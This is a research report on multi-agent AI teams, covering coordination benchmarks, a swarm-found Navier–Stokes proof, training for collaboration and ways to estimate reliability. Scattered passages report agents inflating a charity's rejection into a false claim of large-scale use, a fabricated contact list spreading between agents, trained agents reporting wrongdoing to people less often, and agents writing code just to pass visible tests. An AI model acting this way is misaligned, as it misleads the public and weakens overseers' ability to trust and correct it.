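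*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) lists the human role in the AI Village as setup only, which slightly understates it. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, staff usually set a new goal each week and send one to four more messages to steer the agents. Agents also need approval before they contact people who haven't written to them first.

Such long runs depend on memory. After every 40 actions, the harness prompts an agent to write down what it wants to keep, and the agent then starts again in a fresh context with those notes. When the notes get too long, the agent shortens them. Kozobarich followed the project as an outside observer and reports in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that conclusions tend to survive this process while the doubts and reasoning behind them disappear. This problem can't appear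 in a task that fits in one context.

In one example she gives, the agents built a tool to check whether people qualify for benefits and offered it to the charity Heifer International, which sent a polite and probably automated rejection. The agents treated the reply as a sign of support and put it in their notes for later outreach. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer was using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

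False beliefs also spread between agents. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. According to AI Village, every other agent came to believe it was real, and the group lost more than eight hours.

Anthropic measured a related weakness, misplaced trust, in a controlled test. An agent had to make decisions using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could have identified the liar from the contradictions. As the lying rate rose across tests, the Sonnet models' decision accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

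Agents from different companies don't always give each other a useful second opinion. In a 2026 project to train a leader for the group, GPT-5.5 wrote an inadequate specification and Claude Opus 4.7 accepted it immediately. AI Village's *AIs finetune their own leader* reports that staff eventually had to ask the agents to stop working on a model too small to operate in the Village.

Groups can also correct false beliefs. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro spent weeks convinced that an adversary was sabotaging its computer. After staff made helping Gemini the other agents' goal for the week, those agents talked it out of this belief in one afternoon, with the help of some basic network tests.

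### What an uncontrolled setting can establish

The Village's staff describe these events as existence proofs. The contact list shows that agents from different companies can fail to catch each other's fabrications, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

A model's tendencies are also hard to separate from its history, because the Village has only one copy of each model, with one set of memories. Gemini 2.5 Pro once recorded a series of interface errors in its notes and then attributed its next misclick to another bug, which a copy without those notes might not have done.

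Comparisons over time are just as hard to interpret. The agents raised about $2,000 for charity in 2025 but only $510 in 2026, with much more capable models. Tekofsky (2026) notes in *More capable AI, less money raised* that in 2025 people could join the chat and help, and that viewers were the main source of donations. By 2026, the chat was closed to people, AI fundraisers were less of a novelty, and the agents mostly promoted their fundraising to other AI agents. Nobody can tell from the totals how much each change mattered.

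*Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) uses 100 days of data on 179,062 agents from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A dataset this large allows better estimates of how common a behaviour is, but the people who collected it changed nothing on the site, so researchers still have to infer causes without an experiment.

The Village has also run a few small experiments. In informal trials, single agents were typically about as effective as the whole group on some of the Village's goals, which suggests that the extra agents often added little. These trials are the closest thing the Village has to a solo baseline. But in a contest to win as many games as possible, agents copied each other's choice of game and scored higher than they would have alone. When staff repeated the contest without shared information, agents stuck with the first game they tried.

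Published accounts of the Village may also be skewed, because striking events are more likely to be reported than uneventful days. Binksmith says the staff don't notice much of what the agents do. The staff have released more than a year of transcripts, which other researchers could use to count how often each kind of failure occurs.

### The Navier–Stokes result

In September 2026, a much larger group of agents solved a famous open problem in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could develop infinite speeds. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The agents used an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra and found the proof 88 hours after the first of them started.

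OpenAI's staff did much of the organising. They divided the agents into groups whose members could message each other, and asked some groups to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, which may have reduced the kind of duplication that Anthropic observed. After nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem about fluids without friction, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used the coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed them on in new prompts. The group that found the proof had this guidance.

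The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens working on the problem. Each of the 10,000 agents averaged roughly 270 messages and 13 million tokens, or one message for every 48,000 tokens, so they seem to have spent most of their effort on their own work. OpenAI doesn't describe how the agents divided the work within a group, whether some directed others, or how they caught mistakes.

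More is publicly known about the final check. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that people must still confirm that the statement in Lean matches the original problem. OpenAI published the proof and the Lean files, so outside mathematicians can check this.

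A large team of agents is much easier to use when its results can be checked reliably. Thousands of agents can pursue bad ideas and waste only computing power, as long as someone can recognise a correct proof. The game builders had no comparable way to recognise a good game, and the Village agents spent hours on a contact list without establishing that the list existed.

The result shows that a very large team can do exceptional work, but not how much the teamwork contributed. A single agent could not have produced as much text in the time, since writing 130 billion tokens at 100 tokens a second would take about 41 years. The more useful comparison would be with 10,000 agents that couldn't message each other, but OpenAI reports no such run. Much of the success may also be due to the new model, and Quanta Magazine reports that the solution relied heavily on earlier work by the mathematicians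 Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

The proof is also one success among several attempts. OpenAI set its agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem and a few others, then concentrated on the one that looked most promising. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated that the computing cost several million dollars. OpenAI doesn't say whether a smaller group could have found the proof for less.

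## Experiments that change how agents share information and check work

Changing one part of a team while keeping the model and tasks the same is a better test of the team's design than reading its traces. The change might be to what the agents remember, whom they write to, or who decides that the work is done. A trace can suggest why a team failed, or that early plans helped CooperBench pairs avoid conflicts, but it can't show that a different design would have changed the result.

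### MASBench's three tasks

Chu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MASBench*, tested three kinds of change. Memory gives agents a record of earlier rounds, routing determines who writes to whom, and a protocol sets rules for the form and order of messages. The benchmark has three tasks, and programs score all of them without an LLM judge:

- **Reasoning (300 questions):** Two agents each hold part of the evidence needed to answer a question. The score measures how closely the words of their answer match the correct one.
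- **Scheduling (200 sets of calendars):** Five agents with private calendars must find a time to meet.
- **Game (100 maps):** Four to eight agents have 50 rounds to collect wood, sand and stone and carry them to warehouses. Each agent sees only the squares around it.

The experiments used small or cheap models, such as GPT-5-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-v3.2, which are far behind the best models of late 2026.

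Chu and colleagues also measure efficiency, defined as the score per 1,000 tokens of messages between agents:

efficiency = 1,000 × score / message tokens.

A team that scores 63 with 905 tokens of messages has an efficiency of 69.6. This measure can hide large differences in results. On the easier calendars, DeepSeek teams with memory found 45% of meetings without the protocol and 74% with it, but their efficiency was almost the same, at 88.8 and 88.1.

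In the reasoning task, the protocol requires each line of a message to be a question, a reply or a final answer. It raised the overall scores of all five models, by 0.8 points (DeepSeek) to 7.4 points (Llama 3.1 8B), and cut message tokens by 45% to 73%. In one example, the agents had to say which of two authors had won more awards. The first agent's evidence listed three awards for the first author and none for the second. Without the protocol, the agent named the first author before its partner had sent a message. When it used the protocol, it asked about the second author, learned of four awards and answered correctly. One version of the protocol also forbids a final answer in the first message, and that rule alone would have prevented this error.

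### How five agents find a 20-minute slot

In the scheduling task, each agent has a five-day calendar that it is not allowed to publish. Only two to five slots are free for everyone. In the basic version, the agents negotiate in a group chat, and each must work out its free time from a list of appointments.

In the memory version, a model turns each calendar into a list of free intervals of at least 20 minutes before the chat starts. After each round, a model also updates a shared record of which slots are still possible and which somebody has rejected. To separate the effects of these two additions, Chu and colleagues tested a version with the shared record but the original calendars.

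The protocol then divides the negotiation into stages:

1. Each agent names the mornings, afternoons or evenings when it has the most free time, and a coordinating model picks the two most popular.
2. Each agent proposes two to four exact slots within those periods.
3. The coordinating model merges the proposals into a numbered list, and every agent votes yes or no on every slot. A slot needs all five votes to win. If none does, the agents make new proposals.

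The table shows the share of tasks in which the team agreed on a slot that suited everyone.

| Model | Basic chat | Shared record only | Full memory | Full memory and protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 1% | 2% | 2% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 17% | 27% | 36.5% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 22.5% | 36.5% | 38% | 63% |
| Qwen-Plus | 13.5% | 39.5% | 40% | 63.5% |

For DeepSeek and Qwen, the shared record accounted for nearly all of the gain from memory. The list of free intervals made a large difference only for Gemini. Memory barely helped GPT-5-nano until the protocol let its agents turn a possible slot into a decision.

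One set of calendars shows what each addition does. All five members were free on day 4 from 08:00 to 08:20. In the basic chat, two agents kept proposing a slot on day 3 that a third couldn't accept, and time ran out. With memory, the team kept the day 4 slot on its list, and four agents voted for it. The fifth replied only "Day 4 08:00-08:20", which the coordinating model didn't count as a yes, so the team again failed to schedule a meeting. With the protocol, the slot was one of 15 candidates in the vote, and all five agents approved it in the third round.

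The protocol changes the form of messages, directs the search towards popular periods, and requires every agent to respond to every candidate. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed to DeepSeek's 25-point gain.

Three quite different models ended up within a point of each other, perhaps because the protocol itself now limits them. For example, it may send agents to popular periods that contain no common slot. The system also uses a language model to extract free intervals and count votes, which ordinary code could do without error.

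### Choosing whom to tell

In the game, the basic version has no memory or messages. A score of 100 would match the best of several simple plans made by a program that sees the whole map.

| Model | Basic | Memory | Memory, random recipient | Memory, chosen recipient | Memory, chosen recipient, protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 42.6 | 50.7 | 53.9 | 59.0 | 60.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.9 | 25.8 | 26.3 | 28.6 | 30.4 |
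| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 | 50.1 | 54.2 | 59.0 | 60.1 |
| Qwen-Plus | 38.7 | 53.4 | 53.2 | 59.8 | 62.1 |

Giving each agent a memory of what it had seen more than doubled DeepSeek's score, even without messages between agents. Letting agents message a random teammate then added at most four points, and it slightly lowered Qwen's score. Scores rose by another 2.4 to 6.6 points when agents first decided whether a message was worth sending and then chose who should get it. Part of this gain may come from the option to send nothing.

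Choosing recipients also cut message tokens by 28% to 36%, but making the choice takes tokens too. With GPT-5-nano, the messages shrank from 5,897 tokens to 3,916, while the total tokens agents generated to decide on and write them rose from 8,674 to 10,016. Adding the protocol, which has agents send a short status line and one observed fact, reduced that total to 3,587.

A useful message can still do harm if the recipient trusts it too much. In one run, a teammate told an agent carrying sand that a nearby warehouse had room for the load. When the agent arrived, its own display showed no room for sand. The agent dismissed the display as out of date, tried to unload and failed.

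Chu and colleagues also classified 40 poor runs of each task by their main problem. In scheduling, 17 teams never found a workable slot, 15 misjudged a proposal, and only four failed mainly because of memory. In the game, 19 runs involved wasted or unproductive moves and 11 too little exploration. In the reasoning task, the most common problem was an incomplete answer (16 runs). The researchers drew these runs from the lowest-scoring 30% for each model, setting and difficulty, so the counts don't measure how often teams fail in these ways. The sample also mixes runs with and without the remedies, so readers can't tell which problems the remedies left unsolved.

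### Redesigning ChatDev

Cemri and colleagues tested changes to the agents' authority and to how they check work in ChatDev, a simulated software company whose agents play executives, programmers and testers. Its traces had shown that the product officer sometimes ended a discussion before the chief executive had dealt with all the requirements.

The first redesign clarified the roles, let only a superior end a conversation, and told the tester to look for edge cases, so it changed more than authority. The second allowed repeated revisions until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the work satisfied every review comment, or until a maximum number of rounds was reached. The paper's main text calls this a check against the high-level goal, but its appendix describes only the approval loop.

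The original ChatDev solved 25.0% of 32 programming tasks, which included a chess game and a body-mass calculator. The first redesign solved 34.4% and the second 40.6%. The reported gains of 9.4 and 15.6 percentage points amount to three and five extra tasks, which could easily be luck. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the success rate was already 89.6%, and the redesigns raised it only to 90.3% and 91.5%.

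Even with the better redesign, the agents failed 19 of the 32 tasks. MAST's judge found fewer failures after both changes, especially after the second, but some kinds of failure remained. Cemri and colleagues conclude that such fixes aren't enough and that teams need stronger verification.

They also tested two changes to a maths team on 200 problems, with six repetitions. Adding a verification step to the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy from 84.75% to 89.75%. Splitting the work among a solver, a coder and a verifier gave GPT-4 no significant gain, at 85.50%, but raised GPT-4o from 84.25% to 88.83%. Both revised versions also added instructions for answering problems with missing data, so better checking may not be responsible for the whole gain.

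### The value of a reliable check

Experiments by Mediratta and colleagues on shared codebases indicate how much a nearly perfect check could improve results. The experiments used three open-weight models in two coding tools. In the 70 cases where two pieces of code must work together, a single agent given both requests passed 71% on average. When it could run the benchmark's own tests, it passed 97% and cost about a quarter less.

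No way of dividing the work came close to that. When one agent finished before the other began, the pair passed 71% in one order and 63% in the reverse order. Giving each agent a second turn raised the cost to about 1.7 times that of a single agent, and the better order passed only 70%. An orchestrator cost about half as much as a single agent but passed only 59%.

Developers rarely have a complete set of tests before the work begins, and an agent that can see the tests may write code just to pass them, so the 97% figure is best treated as an upper limit. It still suggests that writing good tests may be a better use of time than reorganizing the agents.

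Other remedies for coding teams have not yet been fully tested. *Claim Plane* (2026) describes a system in which agents declare what they intend to change, so that software can check whether their changes are compatible. As of July 2026, its main evaluation, on 30 pairs of CooperBench features, was still at the planning stage.

### Coordination as a separate layer of design

In their May 2026 study, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov treat coordination as a layer that designers can change without changing the model or its information. The layer specifies which agents exist, who may message whom, who decides, when agents act, how their answers combine, when they stop, and what happens if one fails. If the layer is separate, designers should be able to predict what kind of errors each arrangement will produce.

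The researchers wrote down such predictions before running their test of Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 prediction markets, described earlier. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better. The score splits into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination.

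Uncertainty depends only on the questions, so it was 0.249 for every arrangement. Calibration error measures how far stated probabilities are from actual frequencies. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't.

| Arrangement | Prediction | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score | Tokens per market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher, analyst and forecaster in sequence | Both depend on the first stage | 0.013 | 0.109 | 0.153 | 55,253 |
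| Three independent agents, averaged | Moderate error, high discrimination | 0.020 | 0.110 | 0.159 | 15,362 |
| Orchestrator with specialists | Low error, moderate discrimination | 0.025 | 0.112 | 0.162 | 49,215 |
| Debate over two rounds | Error and discrimination both fall over the rounds | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.170 | 36,015 |
| Discussion until agents agree | Very low error and discrimination | 0.026 | 0.094 | 0.181 | 15,113 |

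Nechepurenko and Shuvalov count three of the five predictions as upheld, which is generous. They include the prediction for discussion until agreement, even though that method was predicted to have very low calibration error and had the highest of the five. The prediction for the sequence would fit almost any result. The clearest test was the prediction that the orchestrator's final review would improve calibration, and it failed.

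Discussion can make forecasts worse. In a market on an oil price movement that did occur, the debating agents ended at a probability of 12% and those that had to agree ended at 15%, while the independent agents gave 58%, the orchestrated team 55% and the sequence 85%. But on an American football bet, the sequence gave 25% and was wrong, while the other four arrangements stayed at 50% because they had no useful information.

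The agents could see each market's price, and copying it would have scored 0.152, slightly better than any of the arrangements. With web search turned off, the agents had little to add to what traders already knew. None of the differences between arrangements was significant, so the researchers estimated how many markets a larger test would need. Confirming that discussion until agreement performs worse would take about 500 markets, and confirming most of the other differences would take up to about 2,500.

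The sequence used 3.6 times as many tokens as the independent agents and scored 0.006 higher. Debate and the orchestrator used two to three times as many tokens as the independent agents and scored slightly lower than they did.

### Which remedies carry over to other tasks

MASBench's protocols worked with several models, but each one suits only its own task. Voting on numbered slots, for example, doesn't help agents carry sand to a warehouse. In MAMUBench, too, each environment needed a different remedy. General-purpose frameworks for agent teams don't supply task-specific protocols by themselves. On 60 of MASBench's scheduling tasks, teams built with CAMEL and AgentVerse solved 7% to 40%, compared with 42% to 67% for MASBench's own design. Ordinary code had already worked out every agent's free time for the CAMEL and AgentVerse teams, so their main difficulty was probably the negotiation.

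A broader approach, more likely to carry over to other settings, is for the team to record what it has settled and require an explicit answer from every agent a decision affects. This would have helped in the Lisbon example, where the lodging worker could have rejected the late arrival if the orchestrator had put it to a vote.

Adding structure can either reduce or increase token use. The reasoning protocol shortened DeepSeek's messages by 71%. In scheduling, memory and the protocol together raised its message tokens from 418 to 905, but the team found 2.8 times as many meetings. The effect on delay also varies. Independent agents can all work at once, while each stage of a sequence must wait for the previous one. Review loops like ChatDev's take even longer when the reviewer sends work back.

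### Whether stronger models still need them

Most of these trials used weak or old models, so they provide little direct evidence on whether stronger models make the remedies unnecessary. In MASBench's scheduling task, the protocol helped the weakest model most, adding 40 points for GPT-5-nano and 24 to 26 for the others. But in the maths trial, splitting the work helped GPT-4o and not the older GPT-4, so a stronger model can also benefit more from a remedy.

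Stronger models may no longer need reminders to do what they can already do. In Anthropic's hidden-profile test, groups of Mythos 5 agents shared private facts far better than groups of other models, without any special protocol. Remedies that supply something an agent lacks should stay useful for longer, because even a perfect model can't use a message that the harness hasn't delivered yet or run a test that nobody has written.

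### Training models to work in teams

Researchers can train a model to collaborate instead of designing a team around its weaknesses. *Compositional RL* (2026) describes several ways to do this: training all the agents on their joint result, training a model with copies of itself, or training only the part that directs messages or combines answers. Its own method trains one model on the results of live collaboration with others.

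A difficulty for all such methods is that a team's final result says little about which messages helped. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, solve this with a task in which they can calculate the value of every message. Each agent sees part of a table that rates several options, and the team must choose the option with the highest total. A program works out the probability P that each agent could assign to the right option, given what it knows. It then calculates the team's surprisal,

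Φ = −Σ log₂ P,

summed over the agents. A message earns a reward for lowering Φ. If a rating raises P from 1/4 to 1/2 for two teammates, it is worth two bits. Repeating a rating that everyone knows earns nothing, and inventing one brings a penalty. Agents also earn rewards for asking useful questions and for using what they learn.

The researchers trained three small models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, and tested them on seven other collaboration tasks, including hidden-profile decisions. All three improved on all seven tasks. Overall, they did better than models trained in the same setting but rewarded only for the team's final result. The agents disclosed more private evidence and ignored their teammates less often. This is good evidence that models can learn to share information across different tasks, though the models tested were far smaller than the leading ones.

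A much larger experiment did not reward individual messages. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as a whole organisation, with a chief executive that can hire up to eight specialists. Every agent runs on the same model and receives the same reward, based on the organisation's total result before a deadline. During training, the share of runs in which agents reviewed each other's work rose from 40% to 67%.

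The trained model scored higher as an organisation than as a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and its average gain across all 16 was 3.6 points. Its score on a test of advanced mathematical proofs rose from 23.8% to 39.0%, but working as an organisation didn't help with coding. Two models without this training, Nemotron 3 Super and Inkling Small, each scored lower as an organisation on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, so the harness alone was not enough to produce the gains.

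Most of the gain in scores came from extra computation. A single agent given as many output tokens as the organisation achieved about four-fifths of the gain, and eight independent agents with a final selection step did about as well as the organisation. The organisation's main advantage was speed. The researchers calculated that it reached similar scores in about a third of the time the single agent needed and just over half the time the independent agents needed.

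Zarov and colleagues also tested how the agents behaved when they came across wrongdoing or received harmful requests. The agents almost always refused to take part, but in two of three scenarios they became less likely to report the problem to people as training continued. The researchers suspect this happened because nothing in the training rewarded such reports, but they haven't tested that explanation.

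## Working out reliability from benchmark scores

Reliability covers more than a benchmark score measures. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) defines it as dependable performance of a system's intended function over a stated period, under stated conditions and with clear evidence. Estimating reliability from a score takes some arithmetic and several assumptions, which usually matter more than the arithmetic.

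### Chains of steps

Suppose a job has ten steps, an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the job. The agent then finishes the job correctly 0.95¹⁰ of the time, or about 60%. With twenty steps the figure is about 36%.

If p is the accuracy of each step, a chain of H steps succeeds with probability s = p^H, so the longest chain an agent can complete at success rate s is

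H = ln s / ln p.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to show how much small gains in accuracy per step lengthen the tasks an agent can complete. An agent that needs to succeed at least half the time can handle tasks of up to 13 steps at 95% accuracy per step, 68 at 99% and 692 at 99.9%.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, that errors are independent and that agents never correct a mistake. Real agents break all three assumptions, with some effects raising reliability above the formula's estimate and others lowering it.

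Accuracy often falls as the context fills up, so the formula overestimates reliability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, cites a 2025 test in which web agents solved 40% to 50% of short tasks but less than 10% when the same tasks were part of a longer history. The agents failed mostly because they lost track of the goal or got stuck in loops.

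The formula underestimates the success rate when agents can correct their errors. If an agent notices and repairs half its errors, 95% accuracy per step becomes 97.5%, and the success rate rises to 78% for ten steps and 60% for twenty. But an agent needs enough information to notice that something is wrong. *LEAD* (2026) finds that long tasks need to be broken up, but that running every step in complete isolation makes errors irreversible. A worker that receives only the previous worker's result can have the same problem.

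Agents' errors are also rarely independent. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested this with 18,000 runs in which one agent handed work to another and a program scored both. When both agents ran on mistral-small-24b, a small model, they failed together in 90.0% of the runs where at least one failed.

Suppose each of two such agents fails 40% of the time, which is close to the rates in the experiment. If their failures were independent, both would succeed in 36% of runs and both would fail in 16%. With a 90% overlap in their failures, both succeed in 58% and both fail in 38%. Assuming independence therefore underestimates how often a chain that needs both agents will succeed, and badly overestimates how much a backup agent helps.

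The agents' failures overlap partly because bad work handed off by the first agent makes the second agent's job harder. Even when the two agents used models from different vendors, both failed in 79% of the runs in which either failed. When the much stronger grok-4.5 went first, the second agent's failure rate dropped from 37% to 6%.

### Solving a task once and solving it every time

*MCPMark* ran each of its 127 tool-use tasks four times. GPT-5 at medium effort, the leading model in 2025, succeeded in 52.56% of runs (pass@1). It solved 68.50% of tasks at least once in four tries (pass@4) and 33.86% in all four (pass^4).

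If every task had the same independent chance of success, these figures would look very different.

| Result over four runs | Expected if all tasks were equally hard | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Solved every time (pass^4) | 7.6% | 33.9% |
| Solved at least once (pass@4) | 94.9% | 68.5% |

Success was concentrated in certain tasks. GPT-5 solved 43 tasks in every run, 44 in some runs and 40 in none. It succeeded in 54% of runs on the 44 tasks it sometimes solved, so rerunning a failed task would often help with those but would do little for the 40 it never solved.

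The average of 52.56% may describe the agent's performance on almost none of a company's requests. The agent will seem dependable if those requests resemble the first 43 tasks and useless if they resemble the 40. Even for the tasks labeled "solved every time", four runs are weak evidence of reliability. An agent with an 80% chance of solving a task will pass all four tries 41% of the time. To be 95% confident that the true chance is above 95%, a tester would need 59 successes in a row.

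Scores have risen a lot since then. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.7 Code* (June 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 92.9%, Kimi K2.7 Code 81.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 76.4% on a later version of the benchmark, MCP Mark Verified. Each company's model ran in a different harness, so small differences in score mean little. Newer models have since replaced these models.

Moonshot AI does not report pass^4. If 92.9% is GPT-5.5's average success rate, its pass^4 must lie between 74% (if all tasks are equally hard) and 92.9% (if it always solves or always fails each task). At the low end, one task in four would fail at least once in four attempts, which matters to anyone who runs the same job every week.

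Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured consistency directly by running 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task in GAIA and τ-bench, a simulated customer service desk. If an agent solves a task in a share p of its runs, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², which is 1 when it always or never succeeds and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Consistency remained low even for the newest models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Overall reliability, which also covered robustness and how well agents judged their own chances of success, had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases.

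### Estimating the cost of a larger team

The same arithmetic can separate how hard the work is from how hard it is to coordinate. In CooperBench's small trial of larger teams, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four, a steeper drop than the added features alone would explain.

A simple model shows how this could happen. Let each agent do its own part correctly with probability q, and let each pair of agents fit their work together with probability c. A team of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so it succeeds with probability

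qⁿ × c^(n(n−1)/2).

The scores for two and three agents give q = 0.89 and c = 0.87. With those values, four agents should succeed 28% of the time, close to the 30.0% observed. The number of connections that must work rises from one with two agents to six with four, so losses would grow quickly even if each connection stayed equally reliable.

One successful prediction is weak support for a model with two fitted values. Khatua and colleagues drew the 46 tasks from only three sets of related features, so they provide much less independent evidence than 46 unrelated tasks would. The decline may also have occurred because the additional features were harder or because software had more trouble merging four sets of changes. It suggests that coordination losses grow with team size, but a proper test would need the same features, more codebases and a solo baseline for each team size.

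### What a checker adds

Suppose a team gets 20% of its jobs wrong and then adds a checker that catches 70% of the errors. If the team repairs everything the checker catches, 6% of jobs are still wrong (20% × 30%).

This assumes that the checker is equally likely to catch every error. Suppose that half the errors come from a misunderstanding the checker shares, so it never catches them. Those errors affect 10% of jobs. The checker also misses 30% of the other errors, which affect another 3% of jobs, so 13% of jobs have an error that gets through. A second checker with the same blind spots would help little, because it would miss the shared errors too.

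| Errors that reach the user | No checker | One checker | Two checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers share no errors | 20% | 6% | 1.8% |
| Checkers share half the errors | 20% | 13% | 10.9% |

The figure of one half is an assumption, but there is good evidence that models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Using one model's answers to grade the others overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because shared mistakes counted as correct.

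The 60% figure can't replace the assumed half in the table because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. It also comes from old models, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors between two different kinds of AI judge. Choosing a vendor's higher-tier model didn't remove the correlation.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that when models make the same internally consistent mistake, a checker has no contradiction to find. High agreement between a worker and its checker is therefore weak evidence that the work is right.

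Using a different model for the checker probably helps somewhat. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiments, swapping one agent's model weakened the link between the agents' failures in all six comparisons, but also switching vendors made no clear further difference. One of the replacement models was also weaker, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the effect came from using a different model or a less capable one. A check that draws on new information, such as running the code or comparing a booking with the calendar, is safer because it can expose an error that both models would overlook.

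Checkers also reject correct work. If this one wrongly rejected 10% of correct jobs, the team would unnecessarily redo another 8% of all its jobs, and might get some of them wrong the second time.

### How much luck is in a score

The margin of error on a score p from n tasks, each run once, is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

at the usual 95% level of confidence. For 48 tasks, the number in MAC-Bench, a score of 50% has a margin of about 14 percentage points either way. If two systems each ran on a separate set of 48 tasks, the margin on the difference between them would be about 20 points. Giving both systems the same tasks usually reduces it.

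The formula is inaccurate for scores near 0% and 100%. The best result in MAC-Bench is 3 solved tasks out of 48, or 6.25%, and an exact calculation gives a range of about 1% to 17%.

Small tests are still common. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026) shows GPT-6 Astra solving 28.0% of 30 app development tasks in September, with a range of 13.3% to 42.0%.

Repeating the same tasks reduces the error from an agent's variation between runs, but not the error from the choice of tasks. If 48 tasks varied as MCPMark's did for GPT-5, even unlimited repeats would reduce the margin of error only from 14 points to about 11. Reaching a margin of 5 points with one run per task takes about 384 tasks.

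### Faulty tasks, old models and the wrong mix of work

A margin of error accounts for chance in the choice of tasks and in the runs, but not for mistakes in the test. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors such as wrong answers or ambiguous instructions in the other 24. An agent that solved every sound task and failed every faulty one would have scored 52% on the original set. On the sound tasks alone, accuracy rose significantly and agents seemed better at judging their own work. A wrong answer key makes an agent look overconfident when it is confident and correct.

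Good benchmark designers test the scorer as well as the agent. For each task in *MCPMark*, an expert completed the work and then altered the result to see whether the checking program detected the change. The designers also re-examined every task that no model had solved.

Other faults push scores up. Agents may have seen the test tasks in training, which researchers call contamination. Albayaydh and colleagues also list leaked solutions and tests too weak to reject bad work. These errors won't reliably cancel out those from faulty tasks, because their effects vary across benchmarks and models.

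Even a sound score can mislead if it comes from a different system than the one being assessed. GPT-5's 2025 result on MCPMark is weak evidence of what a buyer could get from a model in December 2026. It is also a mistake to treat a new model's high score as evidence about an older model running in a custom harness.

An agent's success rate also depends on the mix of tasks it is given. In 2025, GPT-5 solved 76.19% of MCPMark's database tasks and 41.96% of its tasks in Notion, a program for shared notes and documents. If 80% of a company's requests involved databases and the rest Notion, these rates would imply an overall success rate of 69%. With the proportions reversed, it would be 49%.

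Even that calculation assumes that people's requests are as clear as a benchmark's instructions. Rabanser and colleagues had a model write five paraphrases of each task's instructions. Most agents handled tool errors and changed data formats well, but many did noticeably worse when only the wording of the instructions changed.

### Testing one's own system

A company can avoid many of these problems by testing the exact system it plans to use on its own work. The following procedure adapts Rabanser and colleagues' tests of single agents to teams:

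1. Define success and unacceptable failure, then collect tasks from real work in the proportions in which they occur.
2. Run one agent on the whole of each task, with the same model, tools, information and budget as the team.
3. Run both systems at least five times per task, including reworded requests, and report pass@1, pass^5 and the margin of error.
4. Damage some hand-offs on purpose and record what the team does.
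5. Calculate the cost of each success.
6. Grade the failures by how much harm they would do.
7. Repeat the affected tests whenever the model, prompts, tools or workflow change.

Ordinary benchmarks lack step 4 more often than any other step. In the Lisbon example, a tester could remove the last flight's landing time from the flight worker's report, replace it with an outdated time, or deliver the report after the lodging worker has booked. The tester would then see from the trace whether any agent noticed the problem, whether the team repaired the plan, and, if not, how far the error spread.

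Rabanser and colleagues measured robustness by causing tool faults with a probability of 20% and dividing the success rate with faults by the rate without them, capped at 1. By the same ratio, a team that solves 60% of tasks normally and 45% with damaged hand-offs has a robustness of 0.75. The tester should run the same tasks with and without faults, and should include faults taken from real traces, because invented ones may be unusually easy to spot.

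For step 5, the tester divides the total cost, including failed runs and any human checking, by the number of successes. On the Android test, GPT-6 Astra solved an average of 8.4 of the 30 tasks per run at an average cost of $375.70, or about $45 per solved task.

Choosing between a team and a single agent requires comparing their costs as well as these averages. Suppose an agent costs $1 per job and succeeds 50% of the time, while a team costs $3 and succeeds 60%. Over 100 jobs, the team costs $200 more and achieves ten more successes, so each extra success costs $20. The team is worth using only if avoiding a failure is worth more than $20, or if it offers some other benefit, such as speed.

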